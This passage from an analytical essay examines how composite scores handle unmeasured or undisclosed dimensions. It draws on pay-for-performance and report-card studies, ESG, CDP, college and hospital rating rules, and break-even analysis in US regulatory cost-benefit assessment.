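| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The two first-year figures for unpaid care are not statistically significant, so an evaluation that stopped after a year would have found no harm.

Unpaid care did not get worse in absolute terms, which makes the third-year figures hard to interpret. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 25.4 per cent in 2000–1 to 46.0 per cent in 2002–3 and 78.4 per cent in 2006–7. Testing still counts as one of the largest shortfalls because the share would have reached 91.4 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. But improvement often slows as the remaining patients become harder to reach, with or without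 a payment scheme.

The scheme started everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices to show what would have happened without it. Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and found only small errors. This supports projecting one year ahead, but their main result depends on a projection that holds for four years.

Some of the gain on paid activities may also reflect better record-keeping. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked, and practices may previously have asked about smoking without writing down the answer.

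Another objection is that doctors may always have cared more about the activities that the scheme later paid for. In *Sad fact widely known*, a reply to a critic, Doran (2011) points out that the four activities with the highest achievement before the scheme were not among those it later rewarded. This is weak evidence of doctors' priorities, because a practice can do well on these four activities by doing nothing. In the study's data, they all concern drugs that certain patients should not receive, such as a migraine drug for people with angina. Doran argues more convincingly that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just when the payments began.

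### Public report cards for US nursing homes

Public reporting can shift effort without any direct payment. In April 2002, Medicare's administrators began publishing quality measures, including the share of residents confined to bed, for every nursing home in six pilot states. They extended the scheme to the rest of the country that November. Inspectors continued to check each home about once a year on roughly 190 points, many of which the published measures did not cover.

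Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the reported dimensions and worsened on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut spending on staff or other inputs to quality, which suggests that they moved effort from the unreported dimensions to the reported ones.

*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, a companion paper by Lu, compares 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, before and after the scheme began, in the pilot states and elsewhere. Relative to the other states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point in the pilot states, from an average of 4.6 per cent. Three of the five reported measures showed no significant change. Inspectors issued 1.24 more citations for deficiencies per visit, against an average of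 6.7. Nearly all of the increase was for residents' quality of life and the running of the home, where citations rose by 1.03 from an average of 4.5. Citations hardly changed for the aspects of medical and nursing care that the report cards left out.

The size of this effect is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.41 to 1.55. In for-profit homes, average citations rose from 6.84 to 6.98 in the pilot states and fell from 7.23 to 6.96 elsewhere, a relative increase of 0.41. The estimate of 1.24 comes from a model that also adjusts for the homes' characteristics and gives each state its own baseline in each quarter. Lu notes that these quarterly baselines may leave no variation from which to estimate the policy's effect. Replacing them with a steady trend for each state raises the estimate to 1.55.

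With only six pilot states, an unrelated change in a few of them could also look like an effect of the report cards. If inspectors there became stricter because nursing homes were in the news, citations would rise even if care had not changed. But citations for medical and nursing care stayed stable, which is somewhat at odds with this explanation, since generally stricter inspectors would probably have issued more of those too.

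Researchers also disagree about whether the report cards changed much. *Does information matter* uses the same staggered introduction with data from 1999 to 2005 and finds that the report cards were generally unrelated to homes' quality or to demand for places, although homes facing more competition improved more. Lu, by contrast, found that demand became sensitive to the published measures. If families rarely act on a score, a home gains little by moving effort towards it, so there is less reason to expect harm to unmeasured dimensions.

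### Why some studies find no harm

Several of the experiments that Hong and colleagues review found no decline in unrewarded work. When schools in Kenya and India paid teachers for certain results, pupils improved on those results without doing worse on the unrewarded measures. In a study of American health insurers' payments to doctors, neither rewarded nor unrewarded care changed noticeably. A result like this is much less reassuring than the school results, because an incentive that has no noticeable effect on rewarded work cannot show how a stronger one would affect unrewarded work.

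Some unrewarded work benefits from the rewarded work. Lu suggests that homes improved some unreported aspects of care because these required the same work as the reported ones, and that this offset the loss of effort on others. Talking to residents or organising activities for them would overlap less with the work needed for the published measures, and so would have to compete for staff time. There are similar differences in the British data. The rate at which doctors recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis was 11.6 points above its trend, although the scheme didn't pay for it. Perhaps the paid check-ups gave them more occasions to weigh people. But the rate of drug treatment for osteoporosis was 12.8 points below its trend.

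Spare capacity also matters, but workers who have it may still neglect unrewarded work. In the factories, the encouraging letter alone raised output by 9.4 per cent over normal work, and by 21.1 per cent among workers on hourly wages. When Hong and colleagues compared each worker with their own earlier performance, defects did not rise significantly under the letter, so these workers could evidently produce more without becoming careless. Quality fell when workers were paid for each extra unit but not for careful work, which suggests that the relative rewards mattered more than a shortage of time.

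The studies also differ in whether anyone can see the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment at one of the same factories paid a bonus for quantity in jobs where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall. Hong and colleagues also cite a study of academic referees who were paid to meet deadlines. The referees became faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their comments to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. These comparisons involve different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of visibility, but they fit the idea that people keep up the work that someone may hold them responsible for.

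Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes respond strongly to inspections in several core dimensions, and that nearly all of these responses drop immediately once the inspection ends. The study compares periods with and without inspectors, so it does not show effort moving from scored to unscored dimensions. It does suggest that inspection data, which Lu used for the unscored dimensions, may overstate the homes' usual quality. Inspection ratings still predict which homes are better than others.

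A charitable mission may raise the starting level of unscored quality without preventing homes from shifting effort away from it. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality than nonprofit homes on several dimensions, especially those that residents and families find hard to observe. Lu also found fewer citations in nonprofit homes. But after the report cards appeared, citations at nonprofit homes in the pilot states rose by 0.59 relative to nonprofits elsewhere, compared with 0.41 for for-profit homes, and the difference between the two groups is not significant in the full model.

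Agents can also respond by changing whom they serve. Lu found no significant change in residents' health after the 2002 report cards. Cheng (2025), in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers*, reports that when Medicare's administrators later summarised nursing homes' quality as star ratings, homes in California changed both their investment in quality and their *cream-skimming*, the practice of favouring more profitable residents. A study that looks only at how homes treat the residents they admit would miss the change in cream-skimming.

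In all three main studies, agents improved on at least some scored dimensions and did worse on some unscored ones than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. None found that agents abandoned unscored work, as an agent that cared only about its score would in theory. The workers still made fewer than two mistakes per 100 opportunities, and most unpaid medical care kept improving. These results are consistent with people doing some unrewarded work willingly, or fearing the consequences of neglecting it.

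### Dimensions that researchers can observe

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers can only study an unscored dimension that somebody has measured. The studies therefore provide less evidence about dimensions that nobody can measure. Doran and colleagues began with 428 indicators of good care and kept 42. They dropped any that the electronic records couldn't show, along with others for reasons such as changes in medical guidelines. They also left out results such as controlled blood pressure, because they could find no unpaid result to compare with the paid ones. An indicator of whether a doctor listens carefully was unlikely to remain after these exclusions. In the factories, too, quality meant mistakes that an inspector could count.

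The choice of dimensions in these studies could make the harm look smaller than it is. Inspectors could still check the unreported dimensions in Lu's studies, and families could look up the results with some effort. Homes risked a citation for neglecting those dimensions, but might face no penalty if their staff became less kind. Blood tests that carry no incentive payment are similar to those that do, so they are more likely to benefit from the same appointments and equipment.

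But the error could also go the other way. A carer who is kind because she likes the residents may stay kind whatever the score rewards. The evidence on visibility gives some reason to worry more about dimensions nobody can see, but it cannot be used to estimate a change in kindness, because a 23 per cent rise in citations for quality of life and administration does not measure how much kinder or less kind the staff became.

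The studies also compare scoring some dimensions with scoring none, rather than one missing-value rule with another. No factory tested whether workers respond differently when unknown quality counts as zero than when the pay formula leaves it out. The British scheme and the nursing-home report cards also left out the unscored dimensions from the start, so they cannot show how doctors or homes would have responded to a penalty for missing values or an estimate in their place.

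The closest parallel to changing a missing-value rule is the bonus for factory workers already on piece rates. The bonus increased an existing reward, as a switch from a fixed value to exclusion does, and it had little effect on output or defects. This is mild evidence that changing the rule may shift less effort than introducing a score. However, the evidence comes from only two factories, and any effect on defects may have been too small for the experiment to detect. A direct test would randomly assign different missing-value rules to similar agents, keep the pay per composite point the same, and secretly observe the dimension that the score leaves blank.

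## Rating systems that penalise or exclude missing measurements

Without such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from rating bodies that already apply different rules. Some score a missing measurement as a failure, while others leave it out and move its weight elsewhere. Their published methods make it fairly easy to work out what each rule rewards. It is much harder to tell whether a rule changed what agents disclose or measure, because a rating body normally applies its rule to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group.

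### Zero for unpublished company data

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells investors scores of how well companies handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as carbon emissions, workplace safety and board independence. It runs both an older and a newer scoring model. Both rely on public information, and companies lose points for what they don't publish.

The newer model, which LSEG (2026) first documented in March, turns company reports into about 220 indicators, each scored 1 or 0. A company with no published data on a metric gets 0. Some metrics count twice, once for publishing a figure and once for a good result. For example, a company gets one point for publishing how much of its business has a certified safety management system, and a second if the answer is all of it. A company that publishes nothing on such a metric therefore scores lower than one that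 publishes the worst possible figure, so even a company with a bad figure gains by publishing it.

LSEG adds up a company's points in each of twelve themes and converts each total to a score from 0 to 5. In energy and resource use, six or seven points give a 3, and eight or nine give a 4 if they include one required metric. For a company that meets this requirement, one more disclosure raises the score from 3 to 4 if it already has seven points, but doesn't change the score if it has six. So the incentive to fill a particular gap depends on how many others the company has already filled.

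In the older model, LSEG (2026) ranks companies against others in the same industry, or in the same country for governance. It lists "transparency stimulation" among its principles. A yes-or-no item with no data counts as 0, and if the item concerns something undesirable, a company that reports nothing is scored as if it had admitted it.

According to FF News, Refinitiv, which ran the scores before LSEG bought it, used to give 0.5 for an unreported metric. It changed this to zero because giving companies the benefit of the doubt might discourage them from reporting. The disclosure condition supports that concern, since ranks run from 0 to 1 and every company in the bottom half would score higher under the old rule by not reporting. If only reporting companies are ranked, the problem can also grow from year to year, as it does when an evaluator fills blanks with a recalculated average.

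Scoring a missing measurement as zero removes most of the incentive to withhold it, but ranking companies against each other can bring some of it back. To score a figure, LSEG takes the number of companies with a worse value, adds half the number with the same value (including the company itself), and divides by the number that report. If ten companies report their emissions, the worst gets 0.5/10 = 0.05. If an eleventh then reports even higher emissions, it gets 0.5/11 = 0.045, which is more than the zero it would get for not reporting. But the previous worst company now gets 1.5/11 = 0.136, a gain of 0.086. Each of the five lowest-scoring earlier reporters gains more than the newcomer does, so a company that cares only about beating those five might prefer not to report.

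Ranking can also raise a company's score because other companies have missing data. A-Team Insight refers to academic research on score inflation when smaller companies with sparse data join the comparison. Suppose a company beats 9 of 19 rivals and scores 9.5/20 = 0.475, a C+ on LSEG's scale. If 20 small companies with almost no data then join the group and rank below it, its score rises to 29.5/40 = 0.74, a B+, without any change on its part. The newer model avoids this by using fixed thresholds for some metrics and, for others, thresholds based on companies above a minimum market value, which was $317.1 million for 2024.

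It would be difficult to show that the change from 0.5 to zero led companies to report more, because regulators were changing their demands in the same years. *Made to Measure* (Bourne, Schlich and Dodsworth, 2024) mentions the European Union's directive on sustainability reporting and a set of international standards that jurisdictions with more than 40 per cent of the world's stock market value had taken steps to adopt. In their diagram of the market, the three researchers, who work at LSEG, show rating methods influencing companies' reporting habits. This influence is plausible, but the diagram does not estimate its size. More convincing evidence would be a faster rise in reporting on the metrics that LSEG scores than on similar metrics it collects but leaves out of the score. The older model would allow this comparison, since it uses only 186 of more than 860 measures.

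### From an F to "Did not disclose"

CDP, a non-profit, sends companies an environmental questionnaire on behalf of investors and large purchasers. It grades their answers from D− to A, separately for climate change, forests and water. A company that provides very little information can still get a low D, because the lowest level measures how complete the answers are.

Until recently, CDP gave a company an F for each environmental issue on which it failed to respond after investors had asked it to. CDP said the F showed a lack of sufficient information and was "not a reflection of a company's environmental stewardship". Under the 2026 rules, CDP marks such companies "Did not disclose" instead.

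The two labels contain the same information, but readers may draw different conclusions from them. An F is below a D− on a familiar scale, so a reader who has never seen the explanation will probably take it as a very bad result. "Did not disclose" has no place on the scale, so anyone combining it with other grades has to decide how to treat the missing value. Investors can exclude such companies from an average or count them as worse than D−, which restores the F. The new label describes the gap more accurately, but it may also weaken the incentive to respond. Jin and colleagues found in the laboratory that many people are not sceptical enough about withheld information, so a careless reader may think a company without a grade is better than one with a D−.

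The stated purpose of CDP's scores is to encourage companies to measure and manage their effects on the environment. In 2025, more than 22,100 companies disclosed data, and CDP scored nearly 20,000 of them. These totals don't show how much the scoring contributed to disclosure, because customers and investors also pressure companies directly.

CDP (2016) reports that 607 of the 1,252 companies it asked about water responded that year (48 per cent), up from 405 of 1,073 (38 per cent) the year before. Part of this increase is probably real, but some may reflect the change in which companies were asked. In the extreme case where CDP asked all the original companies again and all 179 additional ones responded, the response rate in the original group would have risen only from 37.7 to 39.9 per cent. A comparison of two years also cannot separate the effect of a grade from that of growing investor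 interest in water.

### University rankings and an index of AI developers

The American publisher U.S. News & World Report has used both kinds of rule in its college rankings. In 2007, Michele Tolela Myers, the president of Sarah Lawrence College, wrote in the *Washington Post* that her college no longer collected applicants' SAT scores, and that U.S. News had told her it would assume an average one standard deviation, or about 200 points, below that of similar colleges. Since the college had no average to disclose, the penalty could only pressure it to start collecting scores again.

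Reed College had the data but stopped filling in the U.S. News survey in 1995, in protest at the rankings. In 2019, statistics students at Reed estimated that the college would have ranked 38th among liberal arts colleges on its actual data, instead of 90th. The students had an obvious interest in the result and had to reconstruct part of the formula. If they were roughly right, Reed was still refusing to take part after more than two decades, despite a penalty of about 50 places. An agent that objects to the score itself may not respond to the size of the penalty.

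In its September 2023 college rankings, U.S. News gave test results a weight of 5 per cent. For colleges where fewer than half of the new students had submitted scores, it moved that weight to the graduation rate. This form of exclusion in effect imputes the missing test result from the college's graduation result alone, so it favours colleges that do better on graduation than on tests. The 50 per cent threshold also makes the effect of one more submitted score hard to predict, because just below the threshold, one more score could bring all of a college's disappointing test results into the ranking.

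The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public, such as information about training data. A developer that discloses nothing on an indicator gets no point. Because the index measures disclosure, this zero is an actual measurement rather than a guess about a hidden value.

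The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The rise is fairly good evidence that the index led to some disclosure, because in 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and some of these contained information that had not been public before. But the request and the score came together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition used revised indicators and included several developers for the first time, so its average would have changed even if every developer's disclosure practices had stayed the same. The fall does show that scoring undisclosed information as zero each year is not enough to keep disclosure rising.

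### Exclusion in Medicare's hospital star ratings

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. If a hospital has no result for a measure, CMS leaves that measure out and averages the rest. CMS aims to summarise many quality measures for patients, and one method has to cover hospitals that offer very different services.

Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) note in *The problem with composite indicators* that, under this approach, 87 per cent of specialty hospitals, which report fewer measures than general hospitals, received four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28 per cent of all hospitals. More generally, hospitals that reported on more domains of quality had systematically worse ratings.

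Specialty hospitals may score higher because they really are better, for instance because they perform the same operations every day. Alternatively, the measures they report may suit them unusually well, or describe their work poorly. Exclusion may also give them a high imputed value on dimensions where they would have done worse. Barclay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the differences reflect quality or bias.

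Chance cannot be the main explanation. An average of fewer measures varies more, so more hospitals end up at both extremes. Suppose 28 per cent of hospitals with five equally weighted, uncorrelated domains score above the threshold for four stars. If scores are normally distributed, about 33 per cent of hospitals with the same average quality but only three domains would score above it, as would about 40 per cent of those with one domain. As long as the threshold is above the average, extra variation cannot raise the share beyond 50 per cent. A figure of 87 per cent therefore requires a higher average score, whether from better care or from the choice of measures.

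Deliberate withholding is probably not the main cause either. CMS calculates many of the measures from the bills that hospitals must send to Medicare to be paid. It also reduces the annual payment increase of hospitals that fail to submit required quality data. Because this penalty is separate from the rating, CMS can demand measurements without assuming that a missing one would have been bad. The remaining gaps arise mostly because a hospital doesn't offer a service or treats too few patients for a reliable figure.

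When a hospital doesn't offer a service, Barclay and colleagues regard measures of that service as irrelevant rather than missing. They also point out that some hospitals put more effort into collecting data than others, so two hospitals with equally good care can look different. Of the five health-care composites they examined, four handled missing measures in a way that could introduce bias, and the fifth had none missing.

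Since 2021, CMS has averaged the measures within each of five groups: mortality, safety, readmissions, patients' experience, and timely and effective care. The first four groups count for 22 per cent each and the last for 12 per cent. When a hospital has no mortality score, CMS divides the other weights by 0.78, so safety, for example, rises from 22 to 28.2 per cent. To receive a rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety.

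CMS's main change for hospitals with missing measures is to compare them only with hospitals that have the same number of measure groups (three, four or five). Suppose hospitals with three groups have an average combined score of 0.3 and those with five average 0. If CMS compared them all together, the first set would get more stars. Separate comparisons give each set its own cutoffs, so the difference in averages no longer affects the stars. This is an improvement if the missing measures caused the difference, but it hides a real difference in quality if hospitals with fewer groups provide better care. A patient choosing between two four-star hospitals may also not know that CMS compared them with different sets of hospitals.

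A recent addition to the hospital star ratings gives hospitals a new reason to prefer missing measurements. In the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can't receive more than four stars, and from 2027 it will lose a star. The rule applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, so a hospital with only two is exempt even if both results are poor. LSEG's caps have the opposite effect, because a company that publishes nothing on a required metric can't score above the cap.

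| System | No usable measurement | Who decides that a dimension does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| LSEG, newer model | 0 on the metric | LSEG, by industry |
| CDP | "Did not disclose" if the company gives too little to score | Mostly CDP and those who request data |
| AI transparency index | No point | The researchers, by using the same indicators for all |
| Medicare stars | Left out, and weights rescaled | In effect, the services a hospital provides and its number of cases |

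CMS recommends that developers of new health-care composites report how often data are missing and how the gaps are distributed among providers. Ideally, developers should also show how other rules for missing values would change the results, and explain why they chose theirs. This information would be especially useful to a hospital that suspects it lost a star because it measured more.

### The fairness objection

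Penalising a missing measurement presumes that whoever is being rated could have supplied it. The main objection is that the ability to supply measurements depends on size and wealth. A large company has a department for sustainability reports, while a small one may have to take an engineer off other work to measure its water use.

Measuring a dimension often costs a small agent about as much as a large one, but the reward grows with size. Suppose a measurement costs $100,000, the evaluator counts a blank as zero, and measuring adds 15 points on average, as in the earlier example with a weight of 0.3. If each point is worth 0.02 per cent of annual revenue through cheaper loans and additional customers, the 15 points are worth 0.3 per cent. A company with revenue of $10 billion would gain $30 million, far more than the measurement costs, while one with revenue of $10 million would gain only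 $30,000. Measuring is profitable only above a revenue of about $33 million. Smaller companies keep their zeros even if their results are excellent, so the score partly reflects company size.

Companies also face several sets of questions. Bourne and colleagues compared what four standard setters ask about water alone, and the number of items ranged from 5 in the World Economic Forum's framework to 89 in the European Union's standards. Rating providers add their own requirements, and the four in the study used between 8 and 27 water indicators. The researchers conclude that the growing burden is a challenge particularly for smaller companies.

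LSEG's own documents support the objection, though not entirely consistently. In its summary of the older method, LSEG describes its scores as having minimal biases related to company size and transparency. Later in the same document, it acknowledges that data gaps may arise, particularly for smaller companies, private companies and companies in places where sustainability reporting is less developed, and that missing data may limit these groups' scores. Since companies usually lose points for gaps, this acknowledgement makes the claim of minimal bias hard to accept.

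In 2020, Samuel Drempetic, Christian Klein and Bernhard Zwergel found that larger companies had higher scores in a predecessor of LSEG's database, and that scores were also related to companies' resources for providing data and to the amount of data available. These correlations could reflect penalties for missing data, but large companies may also manage their environmental effects better, for instance because they can afford specialists or because campaigners watch them more closely. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by comparing large and small companies on metrics that both report. If the difference almost disappeared on those metrics, most of it would come from missing data. The test would be imperfect, because the small companies that report are probably the better performers.

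The strength of the objection depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The objection is weak against an index of transparency, because giving a small developer credit for information nobody can see would make the index inaccurate. It is stronger against a score that investors read as a measure of environmental harm. LSEG's newer score falls between the two, since LSEG describes it as an assessment of policies, systems and processes. A company that has never measured its water use probably isn't managing it closely, but a workshop with eight employees may treat them well without a written policy on labour relations.

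Excluding missing measurements helps small participants with good measured results, but it also helps large ones that can choose what to report, so it doesn't automatically favour those with few resources. The specialty hospitals that did so well in the star ratings, for example, were not necessarily poor or short of staff.

### Separate rules for separate causes

The most direct reply to the objection is to penalise only agents that could have supplied the measurement. An evaluator could count a withheld result as zero, use an estimate for an agent that cannot measure, and exclude a dimension that doesn't apply. This treats each gap according to its cause, but it gives every agent a reason to claim whichever cause gets the most generous treatment.

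In this example, the agent with scores of 80 and 60 has a true value of 20 on the third dimension. The table shows its composite score when the evaluator excludes any dimension the agent describes as not applicable.

| What the agent reports | If silence counts as 0 | If silence counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The true value, 20 | 56 | 56 |
| Nothing | 50 | 65 |
| "Does not apply" | 71.4 | 71.4 |

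When a missing score counts as zero, an agent does better by reporting its true score than by reporting nothing, but it gains another 15.4 points by falsely claiming that the dimension doesn't apply. An agent that has never measured the dimension gains 21.4 points by making the false claim instead of reporting nothing. The more harshly a system penalises missing scores, the more an agent gains by falsely claiming that the dimension doesn't apply.

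Checks can remove the gain if they are frequent or the punishment is severe. Suppose the evaluator detects a false claim with probability q, then scores the dimension as zero and deducts a further d points. The agent tells the truth if

q(21.4 + d) > 15.4.

Without an additional deduction, the evaluator would have to detect 72 per cent of false claims to deter them. If it detects one in ten, the deduction has to be more than 133 points, which exceeds the whole scale, so the evaluator would need a punishment outside the score, such as removing the agent from the ranking for several years.

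CDP stated in its 2024 scoring guide that neither it nor its scoring partners verify the information in individual responses. Investors, journalists and former employees may still notice a false answer, and a company that lies to investors takes a legal risk, but the scoring itself offers little protection against false answers. A low number of discovered cases would therefore be weak evidence that false claims are rare, though the lack of verification does not show that they are common.

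Evaluators can also decide which dimensions apply instead of leaving that to the company being rated. In LSEG's newer model, a company's industry determines how much each theme matters. Health and safety is "not relevant" for consulting but critical for transport. If a consulting firm earns more than 10 per cent of its revenue from transport, LSEG uses the higher level. The firm can't declare that safety doesn't concern it, though it could still gain by reporting its transport business as 9 per cent of revenue instead of 11. The rule is also wrong for companies that differ from their industry, such as a consultancy that sends engineers to oil platforms and may face serious risks that its classification doesn't show.

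In the older model, LSEG normally penalises a company for not reporting, but on one item it assumes that a company that reports nothing has no operations in any of a list of critical countries. This is reasonable for most companies, which have no reason to mention places where they don't work. But a company that does operate in those countries scores better by not mentioning it, unless someone else reveals it.

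CDP uses both outside decisions and a company's own judgement to choose which topics the company is asked about. According to CDP's *FAQs*, a company that completes the full questionnaire gets questions about forests or water if a customer or investor requests them, if its industry has a significant effect, if it has identified substantive issues itself, or if it volunteers. A company's own assessment can therefore add a topic but cannot remove one assigned because of its industry. The company can still decline to respond, but if it was asked to disclose, it is marked as having declined.

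Companies can avoid single questions more easily than whole topics. In this questionnaire, some follow-up questions appear only after a particular answer to the main one. BSI, a standards and certification company, advises that a company loses nothing on follow-up questions that don't appear, but loses points on fields it leaves blank. Suppose a "yes" to the main question brings up three follow-up questions, and each of the four earns one point for a completed answer. A company that answers "yes" and can complete only one follow-up question gets two points out of four. If it falsely answers "no", it gets one out of one. It would probably lose points for the false answer at the higher levels, which require evidence of action, so companies that hope only for a D or a C have the strongest incentive to give it.

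BSI warns that answering "unknown" can limit a company to a lower level, and recommends giving an estimate with a clear method instead. This is useful if the estimate is informative. But a company that has no idea also has a reason to give a number, and the evaluator can't tell an invented estimate from a careful one as easily as it could recognise "unknown".

### Exemptions, grace periods and help

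Evaluators can exempt small organisations from some measurements instead of judging each gap individually. CDP gives small and medium-sized companies a shorter questionnaire and scores only their answers on climate change. In 2024, the highest grade these companies could get was a B. From 2026 they can earn an "SME A", which CDP says is not equivalent to an A on the full questionnaire. Readers can tell from the separate name that the company answered fewer questions, so larger companies have less reason to pass themselves off as small.

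Size is easier to check than whether a company has substantive problems with water, but it can also be manipulated. A company that volunteers to take part qualifies on the revenue and number of employees it enters itself, and a group could have a subsidiary respond separately. More importantly, a small company can pollute heavily. A tannery with 40 employees can ruin a river, but it gets questions about water only if somebody requests them or it volunteers, because the industry classification doesn't apply to the short questionnaire. The exemption in effect treats water as inapplicable because the company is small, even if the company affects water.

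Grace periods give organisations time to set up a measurement. CDP leaves its questions on plastics, biodiversity and oceans unscored in 2026 so that companies can build capacity, while it has added rubber, cocoa and coffee to the forest products it scores. An unscored question has zero weight, so a company neither loses points for a bad answer nor gains any by measuring. Its incentive to measure then depends on whether it expects scoring to start soon. Plastics and biodiversity were already unscored in late 2024, and a company that has seen this for several years may reasonably keep waiting. The point floors for new measures in MIPS, by contrast, last for a fixed period and reward participants who report during it.

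A grace period can also encourage false claims before it ends. A company that truthfully describes its use of plastics in an unscored year will find it hard to claim later that the topic is irrelevant to its business, so a company that expects a poor score does better to deny the relevance from the start. An evaluator could reduce this problem by promising not to use the early answers to decide which questions a company receives, but it would then lose one of the best ways to detect a false claim.

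In the older model, LSEG also gives companies time by keeping scores for the five most recent financial years open to correction. A company that publishes missing data late can therefore still improve a recent score. This doesn't help a company that never took the measurement, since it usually can't go back and measure, for example, last year's water use.

The remaining option is to help those being rated to measure. CDP offers guidance, and in 2026 any company can ask for a call to discuss gaps in its previous response, although places for those outside the paid programme may be limited. Since June, CDP has also been introducing an AI tool that suggests answers from documents the company uploads. These services make the questionnaire easier to complete, but they do less for a company that has no documents because it has never installed a water meter. Some of the more detailed support, such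 as a review of the draft response, is part of the paid programme. This help may therefore widen the gap between large and small companies if large ones use it more.

Subsidising the measurement would answer the fairness objection better. In the earlier example, a subsidy of $70,000 would be just enough to make the $100,000 measurement worthwhile for the company with revenue of $10 million. Once a company can afford to measure, an evaluator has good reason to treat a measurement that is still missing as a bad sign. The only respectable explanation left to a company that expects a poor result is that the dimension doesn't apply. An inspector who comes to install the meter can check that claim on the same visit, which isn't possible with a questionnaire.

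## Unquantified costs and benefits in regulatory analysis

Government agencies also decide whether to measure the effects of their own rules. Before an American agency issues a major rule, normally one with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year, it estimates the benefits and costs in dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The resulting *net benefit* is a composite score. An effect without a dollar value counts as zero in that score, even if the agency describes it in detail.

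Suppose a rule on factory waste costs $90 million a year, has health benefits worth $60 million, and makes rivers cleaner, a benefit nobody has priced. Its quantified net benefit is −$30 million, which understates the rule's value because it omits the cleaner rivers. An unpriced cost, such as a loss of privacy, would make the rule look better than it is.

In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled against limits on mercury from power plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected to cost $9.6 billion a year. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, explain that the agency had priced only one benefit of lower mercury, the effect on the intelligence of children whose mothers ate contaminated freshwater fish. It valued this benefit at about $5 million. The agency also described harm to hearts, memory and wildlife, but put no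 price on it. The Court ruled against the EPA because it had ignored costs when it decided to regulate mercury, but the majority also contrasted billions in costs with "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits".

Masur and Posner think a fuller estimate might have saved the rule, but their own example casts doubt on this. They suppose that mercury gives each of 16.7 million exposed adults a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of a fatal heart attack, and that the rule cuts this risk by 2 per cent. The rule would then prevent about seven deaths a year, a benefit worth some $50 million, which is ten times the priced benefit but only half a per cent of the cost. For heart attacks alone to justify the rule, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 260, which is hard to believe. The equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles, and this brought the rule's total benefits to between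 $37 billion and $90 billion. But the EPA had conceded that only mercury counted at that stage of the decision.

### Break-even analysis

The figure of 1 in 260 is the result of a *break-even analysis*, which asks how large a missing value would have to be to bring the net benefit to zero. For the waste rule, with u as the value of cleaner rivers in millions of dollars,

60 + u − 90 = 0, so u = 30.

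The cleaner rivers must be worth at least $30 million a year. If 200,000 people live near them, that is $150 per person per year, which is easier to judge than the total. The same calculation showed that the hospital needed a comfort value of at least 85 to earn its bonus.

Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argues that it helps most when the agency can give a lower or upper bound for the missing value. If the rivers are certainly worth more than $30 million, the agency can go ahead without knowing how much more.

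Analysts can set bounds on the value of an unquantified effect by comparing it with effects that already have a price. If people will pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the *value of a statistical life* is $9 million, and preventing a nonfatal injury should normally be worth less. Sunstein also describes a rule against rape in prisons that cost about $470 million a year. If preventing each rape is valued at $300,000, the rule would break even by preventing about 1,570, or roughly 1 per cent of the yearly total. He approves of this reasoning but adds that the Department of Justice should have explained why it expected the rule to prevent that many.

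The choice of unit can make a break-even value look small. For a rule on wheelchair access to certain toilets, the department calculated that users would need to value the improvement at about $2.20 per visit. Someone who makes 600 visits a year at work would have to value it at $1,320 a year. Errors in the number of units matter just as much. Sunstein suggests that a rear-view camera might make driving and parking easier by at least $30 per car, for a total of $180 million in extra benefits. His draft puts the number of cars at 60,000, which would yield only $1.8 million, so he presumably meant 6 million.

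Sometimes nobody can judge whether the break-even value is plausible. If a financial crisis costs $1 trillion, a $5 billion rule breaks even when it lowers the chance of a crisis by half a percentage point. An agency that doesn't know whether the rule will lower the chance that much still has to rely on a hunch. Sunstein accepts that this is a strong objection, but replies that the agency has at least stated the assumption its decision depends on, so others can test it later.

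Break-even analysis can also mislead when the agency examines only one version of a rule. Suppose a waste rule has a quantified net benefit of −$30 million and an unquantified benefit to rivers. A stricter version would double the river benefit but have a quantified net benefit of −$50 million. The original rule is worthwhile if its river benefit is worth at least $30 million, while the stricter one is worthwhile if the original's river benefit is worth at least $25 million. If that benefit is worth $28 million, the original loses $2 million and the stricter version gains $6 million. An agency that tested only the original would reject it and might never consider the stricter version.

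### Publishing a guess

Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013.

| What the agency put into figures | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All benefits and costs | 2 |
| Some benefits and some costs | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

In 77 of the rules, agencies gave missing data or similar uncertainty as a reason for the gaps. They called an effect unquantifiable in principle in only nine. Such gaps are still common. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 36.7 per cent of 30 major rules in the 2023 fiscal year "did not quantify either costs or benefits", though this wording could mean that one figure was missing or both.

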